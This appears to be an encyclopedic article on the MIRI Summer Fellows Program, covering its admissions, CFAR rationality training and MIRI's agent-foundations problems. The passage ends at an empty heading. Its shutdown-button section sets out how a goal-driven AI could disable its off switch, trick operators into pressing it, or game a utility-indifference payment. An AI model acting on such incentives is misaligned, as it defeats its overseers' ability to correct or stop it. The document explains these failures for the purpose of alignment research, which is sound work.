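# The MIRI Summer Fellows Program: how it was run and what it taught

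## What the program was, and how fellows were chosen

The MIRI Summer Fellows Program (MSFP) was a free residential program for people who wanted to do technical research on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably do what people intend, even when the systems are more capable than people. Two nonprofits, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), ran it in the San Francisco Bay Area every year from 2015 to 2019. Each run lasted two to three weeks. Fellows took CFAR's training in reasoning, learned about the open problems MIRI worked on, and spent several days doing research with MIRI's staff.

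MIRI, based in Berkeley, did mathematical research on alignment in these years. At the start of 2015, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Benya Fallenstein and Nate Soares made up its whole research team. MIRI had just published its agent foundations agenda, a set of open problems about how a reliable and highly capable AI system would reason and choose, and wanted more people to work on them. Malo Bourgon (2016) writes in *2015 in review* that the plan to enlarge the team dates from 2014, when MIRI first saw interest in AI safety rising.

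CFAR teaches techniques meant to improve how people form beliefs, make plans and handle disagreement, mostly in residential workshops of a few days. It grew out of a worry at MIRI. According to Issa Rice and Vipul Naik's *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality*, Yudkowsky kept finding that people struggled to think clearly about risk from AI and often dismissed it, and in 2011 Anna Salamon, who had worked at MIRI since 2008, volunteered to address the problem. Short summer camps on rationality followed within months, and the organisation took its present name in 2012. When CFAR came to train researchers for MIRI in 2015, it was in a sense returning to the purpose for which Salamon had started it.

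### Why 2015

CFAR had its own reason to run the program. By the end of 2014, participants liked its workshops, but it had yet to show that its training could get people to the point of doing direct work on an important problem that lacked talent. Showing this was its main aim for 2015, and alignment research was an obvious place to try. CFAR dropped most of its other declared goals for the year and wrote a good deal of new curriculum. It ran four of its standard workshops in 2015, down from nine in 2014. MIRI paid CFAR to run the summer program.

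The idea came late all the same. Salamon announced the program on the forum LessWrong on April 28, 2015, by Rice and Naik's dating, which was ten weeks before the first day. The organisers told readers frankly that it was a last-minute idea and that they had thought of waiting until 2016. They also said that "this program would not have been planable a year ago", because the Overton window had moved on AI risk. (The Overton window is the range of opinions that people can voice in public without seeming eccentric.)

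Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out in 2014. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, brought together AI safety organisations, leading academics and Google DeepMind staff in Puerto Rico. The meeting led to a widely endorsed open letter and then a grants program with $10 million from Elon Musk. Bourgon credits the response to the book and the conference with much of that year's growth in interest.

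One reader doubted that any of this mattered, since most people who would want such a program had presumably cared about AI risk before it became respectable. The organisers replied that many people in higher mathematics who would have been harder to interest before were now interested and had applied. They added that CFAR had to protect its reputation with a wide audience, and that a program for MIRI now fit that reputation better than it would have a year earlier. This second reason helps to explain why CFAR, which was founded partly because of AI risk, had not already run a similar program.

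### The five runs

The program kept its basic format for five years but changed its name and season. In 2017 and 2018 it was called the AI Summer Fellows Program (AISFP). MIRI (2019) advertised the 2019 run as the "fifth annual" MIRI Summer Fellows Program, so the organisers thought of all five as one series. In the table, lengths include the first and last days, and a dash marks a year for which the announcements give no size.

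| Year | Name | Dates | Length | Place | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | MIRI Summer Fellows Program | July 7 to 26 | 20 days | San Francisco Bay Area | at least 14, as a condition of going ahead |
| 2016 | MIRI Summer Fellows Program | June 19 to July 3 or 4 | 16 days | San Francisco Bay Area | 14 attendees |
| 2017 | AI Summer Fellows Program | September 8 to 25 | 18 days | San Francisco Bay Area | — |
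| 2018 | AI Summer Fellows Program | June 27 to July 14 | 18 days | Bodega Bay, California | 20 to 24 planned |
| 2019 | MIRI Summer Fellows Program | August 9 to 24 | 16 days | Bodega Bay, California | — |

The organisers gave two different end dates for the 2016 run. MIRI's *Announcing a new colloquium series and fellows program* (2016) lists July 3, while CFAR lists July 4. The later date is probably right, because MIRI's *2016 summer program recap* (2016) gives the length as 16 days, which matches June 19 to July 4.

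Before the 2016 program, MIRI described it as "smaller and more focused" than the first. If "smaller" meant fewer people, and not just a shorter stay, the 2015 group must have had more than 14. That would fit the organisers' decision to run the 2015 program only if they found at least 14 good participants.

The 2017 run is the least documented. A researcher who planned to take part announced it on LessWrong in a short post, *AI Summer Fellows Program*, which gave the September dates and compared it to the MIRI program of the previous two years. MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) confirms that the program took place and that MIRI helped CFAR run it, and MIRI's *2017 in review* (2018) lists it among the year's research support activities. MIRI also confirmed the last two runs, calling each "very successful" in its *August 2018 Newsletter* (2018) and *September 2019 Newsletter* (2019).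 MIRI was an organiser, so its praise establishes little more than that the program ran.

### From sign-up to decision

Candidates for the 2015 program filled in a sign-up form on CFAR's website, which took about two minutes, and then had an admissions interview. The organisers wanted both mathematical aptitude and knowledge, but they set no formal prerequisites and accepted people from any country. A two-minute form cannot provide much evidence of mathematical ability, so the organisers must have relied mostly on the interview.

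The organisers also planned for fellows with different backgrounds. Some would be strong in mathematics, while others would already know CFAR's methods or the Sequences, Yudkowsky's long series of essays on reasoning. They intended the fellows to teach one another and to split into separate sections where their levels differed too much. Applications stayed open after the organisers had confirmed that the program would go ahead.

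By 2016 a good part of the sorting happened before anyone applied, because CFAR offered four free programs that summer, each for a different kind of person. There was a camp in Oxford for mathematically talented high school students, a program for students and researchers in machine learning, and a week of strategy and forecasting for people curious about AI safety in general. The MSFP was for people with strong mathematical backgrounds who wanted to do technical safety research. The 14 who came were still varied, and included startup founders, undergraduates and assistant professors, according to MIRI.

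In 2016, MIRI said the program was also a research retreat where its staff and potential collaborators could get to know each other. The first run had already led to hires, so for a fellow who hoped to work at MIRI, admission was an early stage of a longer selection process. MIRI said recruitment was secondary to building skills and teaching its research problems.

In the later years, MIRI's staff conducted the interviews. On March 21, 2018, colm (2018) announced that summer's event in *AI Summer Fellows Program*, which listed a contact address at MIRI. Candidates had until April 20 to submit a short application form, and a MIRI staff member would then interview the finalists.

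The timetable slipped. In the comments on a second LessWrong post from that year, also titled *AI Summer Fellows Program*, one applicant recalled hearing on April 25 that applications were still open, and asked for an answer before May 14 if possible. Another replied that many applicants were comparing notes in an online chat group and, as far as they could tell, none had heard anything. Someone at MIRI had told them that the organisers were still choosing, and that having several decision makers slowed things down. Applications closed on June 8, less than three weeks before the program began, which left late applicants very little time to arrange a two-and-a-half-week absence.

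The 2019 process was tighter, and it is the best documented:

- MIRI opened applications on March 10 and closed them on March 31.
- MIRI staff contacted the finalists for one or two interviews over Skype. On the LessWrong event page, *MIRI Summer Fellows Program*, the organisers put these between April 1 and April 17.
- Every decision was a yes, a no or a place on the waitlist. MIRI promised them by April 30, and by the organisers' later account they went out in April.

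Fellows therefore knew they had been accepted more than three months before the program started. The March 31 deadline was somewhat flexible. One applicant noticed that the form still worked after that date and asked whether there was any point in applying. The organisers answered that they had the application, would probably reply soon, and were about to schedule the final interviews.

By this time MIRI and CFAR staff were also running AI Risk for Computer Scientists (AIRCS), which had a similar mix of rationality and AI safety, and the organisers told applicants how the two programs differed. AIRCS lasted five days, ran about once every two months and included more computer science. The MSFP ran once a year, included more mathematics and was aimed at people interested in parts of "embedded agency", MIRI's name by then for its agent foundations problems. Even so, CFAR's *MIRI Summer Fellows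 Program 2019* invites "mathematicians and programmers", a broader call than the one for strong mathematicians in 2016. The change may reflect MIRI's own needs, since its review of 2017 reported that it had taken on research that relied much more on programming and had changed its recruitment to reach more engineers.

In their announcements and yearly reviews, MIRI and CFAR did not give applicant numbers or acceptance rates, or explain how interviewers scored candidates or weighed mathematics against anything else. It is therefore impossible to tell how selective the program was. In 2015, while they were still recruiting, the organisers told a reader that both the number and the quality of applications seemed good.

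### Cost, place and conditions

Fellows paid no fee. In 2015 the organisers also offered people with exceptional financial need scholarships for part or all of their travel costs. In 2016 MIRI gave every fellow free room and board and helped some with travel, and in 2019 food and lodging were again free.

These terms were generous by the standards of CFAR, which charged for its much shorter ordinary workshops. In 2015 those workshops netted about $31,000 each on average, not counting the cost of staff time. The MSFP could be free because somebody else paid for it. Bourgon lists the first run among the events that MIRI sponsored.

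The last two runs took place in Bodega Bay, a small town on the coast north of San Francisco, at a site the organisers described in 2019 as CFAR's workshop venue. According to Rice and Naik, CFAR announced in February 2018 that it had acquired a permanent venue, and it expected to start hosting workshops there that June or July. The 2018 fellows arrived on June 27, so they were probably among its first guests.

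In 2019 MIRI required fellows to be able to stay on site, "largely undistracted", for the whole program. The organisers would rule out, for example, someone with a major appointment in another city or a large academic or professional deadline just after the program ended. Free board removed most of the expense of coming, but a fellow still needed two clear weeks and nothing urgent due right afterward. A student on vacation can manage that more easily than someone with a job or a thesis to hand in.

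### Complaints about timing

Some readers of the 2015 announcement complained about the timing. One pointed out that most people would already have made summer plans, and that taking three weeks away from work or study requires a lot of notice. Another suspected that the better candidates were more likely to have other plans. A third asked in what way the program was conditional, because a fallback such as an internship is hard to arrange late. The organisers replied that the program depended on reaching 14 participants, and they later announced that it was definitely on.

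The organisers conceded part of the criticism about short notice, which they attributed partly to too little advance planning and partly to an unusual willingness to try things that seemed good even on a rushed schedule. They said an early rationality camp had come about in the same way and had gone so well that it led to the founding of CFAR. Their critic replied that the same event would have been strictly better if someone had thought of it earlier, but allowed an exception for ideas that make sense only in the light of new information. The organisers were in effect claiming that exception with their remark about the Overton window. This is a fair defence of the first year, but it could not have excused a second rushed year. The notice grew to 14 weeks in 2018 and almost five months in 2019.

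In 2018 a reader who would otherwise have been interested in attending objected that the program overlapped with three large research conferences, ICML (machine learning), IJCAI (artificial intelligence) and AAMAS (autonomous agents), and suggested scheduling around them. Because the organisers wanted people able to do technical AI research, the overlap was a real drawback, though nobody knew what share of likely applicants went to such conferences. The organisers replied that these were the best dates they could find given academic calendars and the availability of their own staff. They promised to consider the conference calendar the next year, and said ICML's move to early June in 2019 would probably help. The 2019 program began on August 9, two months after that year's ICML.

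## The rationality training

In both 2018 and 2019, the organisers listed four skills they wanted fellows to improve. The lists follow the same order, so the changes between them are easy to see.

| | 2018 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | CFAR's techniques, from its introductory workshops and its advanced ones for alumni | Understanding what drives human thinking, including one's own biases and blind spots |
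| 2 | Epistemic rationality (forming accurate beliefs) for AI's foundations and other "philosophically tricky problems" | Epistemic rationality, especially deconfusion |
| 3 | Forecasting AI and the effects of alignment interventions | Knowing the field's open questions and main disagreements, and judging proposals |
| 4 | Technical alignment research, with attention to one's own habits of thought | Generative research skill: finding good questions, making progress on them and sharing it |

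The first skill changed mostly in wording. In 2018 the organisers named the classes it came from, while in 2019 CFAR said it was meant to make people less likely to fool themselves or "gloss over our confusions".

In 2018, the model for the second skill was Yudkowsky's Sequences. One example was anthropics, the study of what a person can infer from their own existence, where it is easy to get lost in words. In 2019 the emphasis moved to deconfusion, MIRI's word for working on a question until one can think about it without contradiction or muddle. Fellows would practise noticing gaps in an argument and asking why they believed what they believed, particularly about the future of AI.

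The third skill changed most. It was originally forecasting, with Bostrom's *Superintelligence* as the model, but became knowing what leading researchers disagreed about and why a question can look pressing or unimportant depending on one's assumptions. MIRI still promised a grounding in "the MIRI perspective on AI safety", so fellows probably met rival views mainly through MIRI's staff.

Under the fourth heading, the 2018 organisers promised crash courses in reflection, logical uncertainty and decision theory, all MIRI topics. In 2019 they named no topics there and wrote instead about finding a good question, collaborating, and sharing progress through talks and papers. As a whole, the 2019 list puts more weight on independent judgement. Both lists describe aims, and the organisers published no test of whether fellows met them.

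### Four of CFAR's techniques

CFAR and MIRI did not publish a timetable, so outsiders cannot tell which classes the fellows took. CFAR's *August Newsletter* (2018) describes that year's participants putting "some of our more advanced content into practice", but does not name any of it. CFAR's *August Newsletter* for 2019 reports that 31 mathematicians, programmers and researchers came that year. The four techniques described below were standard material at CFAR's workshops in these years, and all are classes in its handbook.

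**Trigger-action plans** are for turning good intentions into habits. Each plan pairs a trigger the person is sure to notice, such as a particular sight or movement, with an action small enough to do at once. The person rehearses the pair in their imagination several times, and adjusts it if they miss the trigger in real life. A mathematician might decide, "When I write 'clearly' in a proof, I will stop and write out the missing step." Psychologists study these plans as "implementation intentions".

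**Murphyjitsu**, named after Murphy's law and jujitsu, is a way of finding the weak points in a plan. The planner imagines that the deadline has passed and the plan has failed, then notices how surprised they are. If they are not very surprised, they ask what went wrong, take the first plausible story that comes to mind, and change the plan to prevent it. They repeat this until failure would shock them. The method depends on gut expectations, which CFAR calls the "inner simulator". It should therefore work better for finishing a draft on time, which most researchers have failed to do before, than for guessing whether a new line of research will succeed.

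**Focusing** is a technique from the philosopher and psychotherapist Eugene Gendlin. A person sits quietly with a problem and waits for a vague physical sense of it, such as tightness in the chest. They try words or phrases to describe the feeling until one brings a small sense of relief or recognition, then ask what about the problem feels this way. Researchers often sense that an argument is wrong before they can say why, and Focusing gives them a way to examine that sense. But a phrase can fit the feeling and still be false, so the result is a hypothesis to check.

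**Double crux** is a technique for two people who disagree. Suppose Ana believes a claim A and Ben rejects it. Each looks for a crux, which is another claim B that would change their mind about A if they changed their mind about B. If they find a crux that they share and also disagree about, they stop arguing about A and investigate B, which is ideally easier to settle. They can repeat the process on B. The technique works less well when someone's belief rests on many weak reasons, because then no single claim is a crux.

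Reading the steps is probably a poor substitute for practice. Sabien (2021) warns in the *Participant Handbook* that neither the book nor the workshop is a set of straightforward instructions for thinking better. CFAR still teaches much of this material. After about five years of hibernation, it ran pilot workshops in November 2025 and January 2026. It describes the content as roughly two thirds classic and one third new, with the new part mostly about applying the techniques without overriding one's own inner processes.

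### Why teach this to mathematicians?

The skills listed in the announcements suggest why the program included rationality training, though the organisers did not explain their reasoning there. Alignment research gives little feedback, so researchers can be confused for a long time without anything going visibly wrong. They have to notice the confusion themselves, and CFAR's training is meant to help them do so.

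Some parts of the work gave more feedback than others. In these years nobody could test a theory about controlling AI far more capable than people, because no such AI existed. Mathematics did give feedback, since a false theorem has a counterexample and a colleague can find the gap in a bad proof. But if a researcher's definition fails to capture the intended idea, such as trust between an agent and its successor, a valid proof about that definition won't reveal the mistake. Because much of MIRI's work was looking for the right definitions, the argument about scarce feedback is stronger for its fellows than for most mathematicians, or for people who could run experiments on existing machine learning systems.

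Researchers have colleagues who can help them notice confusion, so the next step in the argument, that they must do it unaided, is too strong. Fellows worked alongside one another and MIRI's staff, and double crux requires a second person. Still, colleagues who share an assumption are unlikely to question it, and there is some reason to worry that this happened at CFAR. In CFAR's 2025 fundraising post, Salamon writes that at the old workshops she paid most attention to participants who might do good safety work, which meant ability in mathematics or computer science "plus thinking in MIRI-ish ways". She now thinks this narrowed the alumni community. Her criticism concerns CFAR's workshops in general, but the MSFP also had a recruiting purpose, so any fellows who hoped to be hired had a reason not to voice doubts about MIRI's research.

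The remaining claim is that training helps. Mathematicians already spend years learning to spot missing steps in proofs, so CFAR's classes would have to add something, perhaps by extending this habit to informal claims, which have no agreed standard of proof. This is plausible, but it is the step in the argument that most needs evidence.

### Bucket errors

The training was meant to catch mistakes such as the bucket error, in which somebody treats separate questions as if they had to share one answer. *Bucket Errors*, a CFAR handbook chapter based on an idea that Salamon had described in a 2016 essay, gives the example of a girl named Sally, whose teacher points out that she has misspelled "ocean" in a story. Sally insists that she hasn't, bursts into tears and hides in a closet, shouting that she can too be a writer. She has put "Did I spell this correctly?" and "Can I be a writer?" in the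 same bucket, so a "no" to the first would also be a "no" to the second.

The chapter also puts this in logical form. Sally holds an unspoken belief that X implies Y, where X is "I misspelled a word" and Y is "I cannot be a writer". When evidence for X arrives, she does not want to conclude Y, and since she cannot see that the implication is false, she denies X. On this account, her denial is a stopgap that protects her from a worse mistake, so telling her to be brave and face the facts would not help.

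CFAR suggests that when you flinch from a piece of information, you ask what would be bad about believing it. If the answer is "then I would have to do N", CFAR suggests reminding yourself that you can accept the information and decide about N separately. Such flinches are common in research. One researcher may avoid searching the literature because finding their idea already published would make them doubt their ability. Another may refuse to look at a flaw in a proposal because admitting it would seem to mean abandoning a year's work.

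People can also have too many buckets. One workshop graduate with low self-esteem realised that they had filed every compliment under a particular person or occasion, and had never gathered them under the question "Am I well liked?" They began to do so deliberately, and reported that their mood improved. This is only one anecdote, and the handbook states that the bucket idea came from CFAR's staff and "has no formal research behind it", though most alumni found that it rang true. A related and better-studied effect is question substitution, which the psychologist Daniel Kahneman helped to document, where people answer an easier question in place of a hard one without noticing.

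In the opening of "Intentional Bucket Errors", reprinted in the *AI Alignment Writing Day Roundup #1*, MIRI researcher Scott Garrabrant argues that bucket errors can sometimes be useful and that people might want to have some on purpose. LessWrong's *Bucket Errors* page dates the post to August 22, 2019, two days before that year's program ended. A commenter offered as another example the list of problems that motivated updateless decision theory, in which an agent acts on the policy it would have chosen before seeing its evidence. The commenter's point was presumably that treating several separate puzzles as one problem helped somebody find one theory for them all.

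Mathematicians often do this, and many good generalisations began as a suspicion that two things were the same. The suggestion is compatible with CFAR's account as long as the researcher remembers merging the questions and can separate them again. Sally cannot separate hers because she does not know she has merged them. The risk is that deliberate merging becomes a habit and the researcher, like Sally, stops noticing it.

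### Does the training work?

The best evidence concerns CFAR's ordinary workshops, which lasted about four days. Nobody has published a comparable study of the MSFP, which was several times longer and had different participants.

For the *2015 Longitudinal Study*, Dan Keys, a research associate at CFAR, surveyed people who attended workshops between February 2014 and April 2015. He asked 196 people to answer questions about a week before their workshop and again roughly a year later, and 135 completed both surveys. He reports the changes as effect sizes (d), meaning the average change divided by the standard deviation of the scores before the workshop. A d of 0.3 would move an average participant from the 50th percentile of the original group to the 62nd.

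| Measure | Effect size (d) | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Effective approaches to projects | 0.45 | yes |
| Emotions help more than they hinder | 0.41 | yes |
| Satisfaction with work, school or career | 0.36 | yes |
| Rate of acquiring useful techniques | 0.34 | yes |
| Conscientiousness | 0.24 | yes |
| Happiness | 0.19 | yes |
| Reasoning puzzle | 0.19 | no |
| Income | 0.05 | no |
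| Useful conversations about one's own thinking and work | 0.02 | no |
| Hours worked | -0.10 | no |

Of the 24 measures, 13 improved significantly. Chance alone would produce about one, so either the participants' lives had changed or the way they described them had. Because the study had no control group, it is harder to show that the workshop caused the change.

To account for the people who skipped the second survey, Keys extrapolated from those who answered late, and the combined effect fell only from 0.54 to 0.51. He also checked whether participants would have improved anyway. Conscientiousness normally rises by about 0.03 a year at their age, far less than the 0.24 he found. People may also sign up when life is going badly and then recover. His evidence on this is thin. He asked five colleagues whether participants tended to arrive at a high or a low point, and they disagreed.

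Self-report is a bigger worry because, as Keys points out, a workshop can teach people which answers sound good. He singles out the items on planning for obstacles and having emotions that help, which belong to the two measures with the largest effects in the table. Murphyjitsu, for example, is explicitly about planning for obstacles, so graduates would know what CFAR hoped to hear.

The results about reasoning are the most relevant to the MSFP, and they are the weakest. Keys included four short tests of bias, though he did not set out to study how accurately people form beliefs. Three were uninformative because the participants showed no measurable bias to begin with. The fourth was a puzzle: Jack is looking at Anne, and Anne is looking at George. Jack is married and George is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried person? (Yes, whether or not Anne is married.) Before the workshop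 34% got it right, and afterwards 43% did, a difference that could easily be due to chance. These tests do not support the claim that the training improved reasoning, though they cannot rule it out.

CFAR had run a small randomised trial in 2012, with 15 people admitted and 17 controls. It found gains in emotional stability and in people's confidence that they could solve problems, but no visible rise in income, happiness or exercise after a year. A trial this small could have missed anything except a large effect.

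Later measures were closer to CFAR's goals and further from standard psychology. *No standard metric for CFAR workshops?* quotes a 2016 survey of alumni, in which CFAR's staff judged that 18% had moved to a substantially better, high-impact path with significant help from CFAR. That figure relies on the alumni's memories and on the staff's opinion of which careers matter. In the same discussion, Keys described the standard psychological measures as mainly a sanity check that the workshops were doing something. The results came months late and were too noisy to compare one workshop with the next, so they were of little use for improving a class. Feedback was also poor in the field CFAR was trying to prepare people for.

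In *Progress Report & Future Plans*, CFAR (2019) counted 66 technical alignment researchers at MIRI, two university centres, and the DeepMind and OpenAI alignment teams. Of these, 38 had attended a workshop of some kind, and CFAR judged that workshops had played a real causal part in the careers of at least 15. It acknowledged that neither its staff nor the participants could say with much confidence what these people would have done otherwise. The count also measures whether people entered the field, and a workshop can lead them there through friendships and job offers without making them think more clearly.

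## The mathematical problems fellows were taught

MIRI's half of the curriculum came from its agent foundations agenda. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, asked what theory people would need before they could justifiably trust an AI system smarter than themselves. They thought testing would not be enough, because a capable system can find solutions nobody thought to test for. In one experiment they describe, an evolutionary program had to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The program turned the tracks on its circuit board into a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby computers.

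The agenda has three parts. The largest, highly reliable agent designs, covers how a system should model the world, reason and make decisions so that it reliably pursues whatever goal it has. Error tolerance is about building systems that let people correct them, since the first designs will contain mistakes. Value specification is about giving a system the right goals. For example, a system trained on scenes of happy people labelled "good" might rate human-shaped machines imitating happiness just as highly.

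Soares and Fallenstein picked problems that people could start on immediately, that few others were studying, and that mattered for alignment more than for AI in general. They also wanted problems that nobody could safely leave to AI. If a system has an incentive to deceive its programmers, the programmers should not rely on it to work out how to remove that incentive.

MIRI wanted an ideal for intelligence in general, similar to the one that exists for computer chess. In 1950 Claude Shannon described ideal chess play as a search through the tree of possible moves. The full tree is far too big to build, but programmers can use the idea to understand what a practical chess program is approximating.

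### What the fellows covered

The three crash courses that MIRI promised in 2018 all belong to the first part of the agenda. Corrigibility, which means not resisting correction or shutdown, comes under error tolerance and was not among them. The evidence that fellows studied it is indirect. According to MIRI, the 2016 fellows took a two-day course in its research agenda, and the agenda included corrigibility. In 2019 Evan Hubinger wrote a post on corrigibility for the writing day, and MIRI listed it among the highlights. So at least one person worked on it at the program, but this does not show that anyone taught a class on it.

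By 2019 the organisers were looking for people interested in embedded agency. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) explain the term in *Embedded Agency* with two characters. Alexei plays a video game from outside it, affects it only through the controller, and can hold the whole game in his head. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change and is smaller than it, so she cannot hold a full model of it. She is made of the same stuff as everything else, so she can study and alter herself, and her own choices are among the facts she has to reason about.

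Most theories of rational choice describe an agent like Alexei. The best known in this field is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an agent that considers every computable environment and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. No computer could run AIXI exactly, so none of the environments it considers can contain it. A real AI system is in Emmy's position, which causes each of the problems below. Demski and Garrabrant also count corrigibility among the open problems of embedded agency, which makes it more likely that the 2019 fellows encountered it.

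### Trusting a successor

An AI system that builds a successor smarter than itself, or rewrites itself into one, cannot check that the successor is safe by working out everything it would do. If the system could do that, the successor would not be smarter. MIRI named the problem of reasoning under this limit Vingean reflection, after the novelist Vernor Vinge.

The obvious alternative is to trust the successor's methods. Say that parent and successor both act only when they can prove an action safe, and both use the same proof system, T. The parent would like to reason: "My successor acts only on what T proves, and what T proves is true, so its actions will be safe." A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 blocks this. It holds for any statement P and for any standard proof system strong enough to do arithmetic:

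> If T proves "if P is provable in T, then P is true", then T proves P.

In symbols, with □P for "P is provable", this is □(□P → P) → □P.

To trust its successor about an action b, the parent has to prove "if T proves that b is safe, then b is safe". By Löb's theorem, T then proves that b is safe. To trust the successor about every action, the parent would need T to prove that every action is safe, including the dangerous ones. If T proves only true things, the parent can trust its successor only about actions it can already prove are safe, so it has little need for a smarter successor. MIRI calls this the Löbian obstacle.

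A parent system can verify a successor that uses a weaker proof system than its own. But then each generation has to reason with less than the one before, while a self-improving system needs its successors to reason with more.

In 2015 Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar found a partial way round, using a proof-checking program called HOL. As Bourgon describes the result, they specified an infinite chain of reasoning systems in which each trusts the next, provided that a task can't be passed along forever. Without that condition, each system could put off a task because it trusts the next one to do it, and the task would never get done. MIRI's researchers disagreed about what else a real system would need, and about whether anyone could do much better without a full theory of logical uncertainty.

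### The five-and-ten problem

Löb's theorem also causes trouble for an agent making a very easy choice between a $5 bill and a $10 bill when it cares only about money. Demski and Garrabrant write the agent and its world as two short programs, each with access to the other's code. The world program pays out whatever the agent takes. The agent searches for a proof of a sentence of the form "if I take the $5 I get x, and if I take the $10 I get y". It takes the $5 if it finds a proof where x is greater than y, and the $10 otherwise.

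If the search is long enough, the agent always takes the $5, even though one would expect the search to fail and the agent to take the $10. Let P be the sentence "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get $0".

1. Suppose P is provable. Then the agent finds the proof and takes the $5.
2. The world pays $5, so the first half of P is true.
3. The agent does not take the $10. In formal logic, "if A then B" is true whenever A is false, so the second half of P is true as well.
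4. Therefore, if P is provable, P is true. The agent's proof system can prove this by going through the same steps.
5. By Löb's theorem, the system proves P. The agent finds that proof and takes the $5.

The agent's proof is valid. "If I take the $10 I get $0" is true, but only because the agent does not take the $10. The agent will not find an error by thinking more, and it will not learn from experience because it never tries the $10.

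The agent needs a counterfactual, a claim about what would happen if it did something it is not going to do. This is hard to define for a fixed program, because the action it does not take is logically impossible, like 7 being even. Probabilities do not solve the problem, because if the agent is certain it will not take the $10, the probability of any outcome given that it does take it is zero divided by zero.

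Demski and Garrabrant admit that they "slightly cheated" by having the agent take the $10 by default and the $5 only if it finds a particular proof. An agent that looks for any proof about its payoffs and takes the better-looking action need not fail in this way, but its choice then depends on the order in which it searches, which is not a good basis for a decision.

The same gap in the theory appears when a program plays the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. In this game each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. A player that treats the copy's move as fixed will defect, even though the copy is certain to do the same. A good theory would account for the link between the two moves, but Soares and Fallenstein point out that it is unclear what counts as a copy. The other program might be written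 in a different programming language, or make the same move only 98% of the time.

### Probabilities for mathematical claims

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about something that calculation or proof could settle. Ordinary probability theory does not allow for it. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, every other statement implies it, including 1 + 1 = 2. By the rules of probability, a claim must be at least as likely as anything that implies it. So if the digit is a 7, an ideal reasoner would have to be as sure of that as of 1 + 1 = 2, before doing any calculation.

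People manage better than this, and MIRI tried to describe what good reasoning would look like. A good reasoner must respect known logical relations. If a computation can print only one number, the probabilities of "it prints a 3" and "it prints a 7" must add up to at most 1, even if nobody can run it. A good reasoner must also learn from patterns. Someone who has seen enough digits of π should come to expect 8 and 3 equally often, even without a proof. Bourgon reports that in 2015 MIRI found one algorithm for each requirement, and that the two seemed incompatible.

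*Logical Induction* (2016) met both requirements with a single method, which treats the reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a reasoner that gives the statement a probability of 60% will buy or sell the share for 60 cents. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader using an efficient (polynomial-time) strategy can make unlimited profits by trading at its prices while risking only a limited loss.

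Suppose the reasoner prices "it prints a 3" and "it prints a 7" at 60 cents each. A trader sells one share of each for a total of $1.20. At most one of them can pay out $1, so the trader keeps at least 20 cents. Or suppose the reasoner keeps pricing "the next digit of π is a 7" at 20 cents. A trader who sells that share for every digit collects 20 cents each time and pays out $1 about one time in ten, for an average gain of 10 cents. Neither trader can keep profiting forever from a logical inductor's prices. For distant digits of π, the price settles near 10 cents, as long as there is no efficient way to predict them.

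Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computable logical inductor exists for any process that keeps producing new theorems. They list twelve properties that earlier writers wanted such a reasoner to have. They designed their method to have two of them, being computable and being impossible for efficient traders to exploit, and the other ten followed.

Logical inductors also learn accurate beliefs about their own beliefs, and expect their later beliefs to be better than their present ones. They avoid the paradox that Löb's theorem might seem to create because they assign probabilities to their beliefs and do not need certainty. This helps with the trust problem, though trusting one's own future beliefs is easier than trusting a different system that will act on its own.

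"Logical Induction" describes its method as a partial solution. The theorem shows that a program exists, which falls far short of providing one fast enough to use. Many of its guarantees hold only in the long run, so a logical inductor may be badly wrong about the particular claim someone needs today.

### The shutdown button

Modern programs do not resist being switched off, but a system that pursues a goal and understands its situation might, because it cannot achieve the goal once it is off. This would do no harm if its goal were exactly right since, as the *Off switch game lecture* explains, such a system would shut itself down whenever continuing did more harm than good. But programmers can only approximate the goal they have in mind, so they need an off switch that works even when the system expects to do good by continuing.

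In one example, a system gets a utility of 10 if it finishes its work and 0 if it is shut down first. There is a one-half probability that its operators will press its shutdown button. The system can disable the button or trick the operators into pressing it, and either action lowers its utility by 1. The table gives the expected utility of each choice for three sizes of reward that the system gets if it shuts down when the operators press the button.

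| What the system does | No payment | Payment of 14 | Payment of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the button alone | 5 | 12 | 10 |
| Disables the button | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Tricks the operators into pressing it | -1 | 13 | 9 |

With no reward for being shut down, the system disables the button. If the reward is too large, it arranges its own shutdown. A reward of exactly 10 makes up for the work it loses, so it gains nothing from interfering either way. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher who worked with MIRI, devised this method, which he called utility indifference.

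The method leaves much unsolved. An indifferent system has no incentive to protect the button, and will take it apart for spare wire if doing so raises its utility by 0.5. It also has no incentive to put a button on any new system it builds.

A less obvious flaw appears when the value of the work is uncertain. Say it is worth 15 with good luck and 5 with bad luck, each equally likely, so it is worth 10 on average. The designers set the payment to the average value of the work in the cases where nobody presses the button. The system can now give up 1 to arrange for someone to press the button whenever its luck is bad. The remaining cases are all worth 15, so the payment rises to 15 too. After subtracting the 1 it gave up, the system expects 14 instead of 10, although its work is no better.

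Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues ran into this problem in *Corrigibility* (2015). Koen Holtman, who has also worked on the subject, writes that the paper's main contribution was to set out what a corrigible system should do, and that it then showed that its own design failed because it created incentives to "manage the news". Holtman thinks Armstrong and others published a correct design in 2017. Even a correct design would solve only the button problem. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a system that reasons as though it may be flawed in ways it cannot see, but had no formal definition of this broader goal.

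### Dewey's doubts and MIRI's reply

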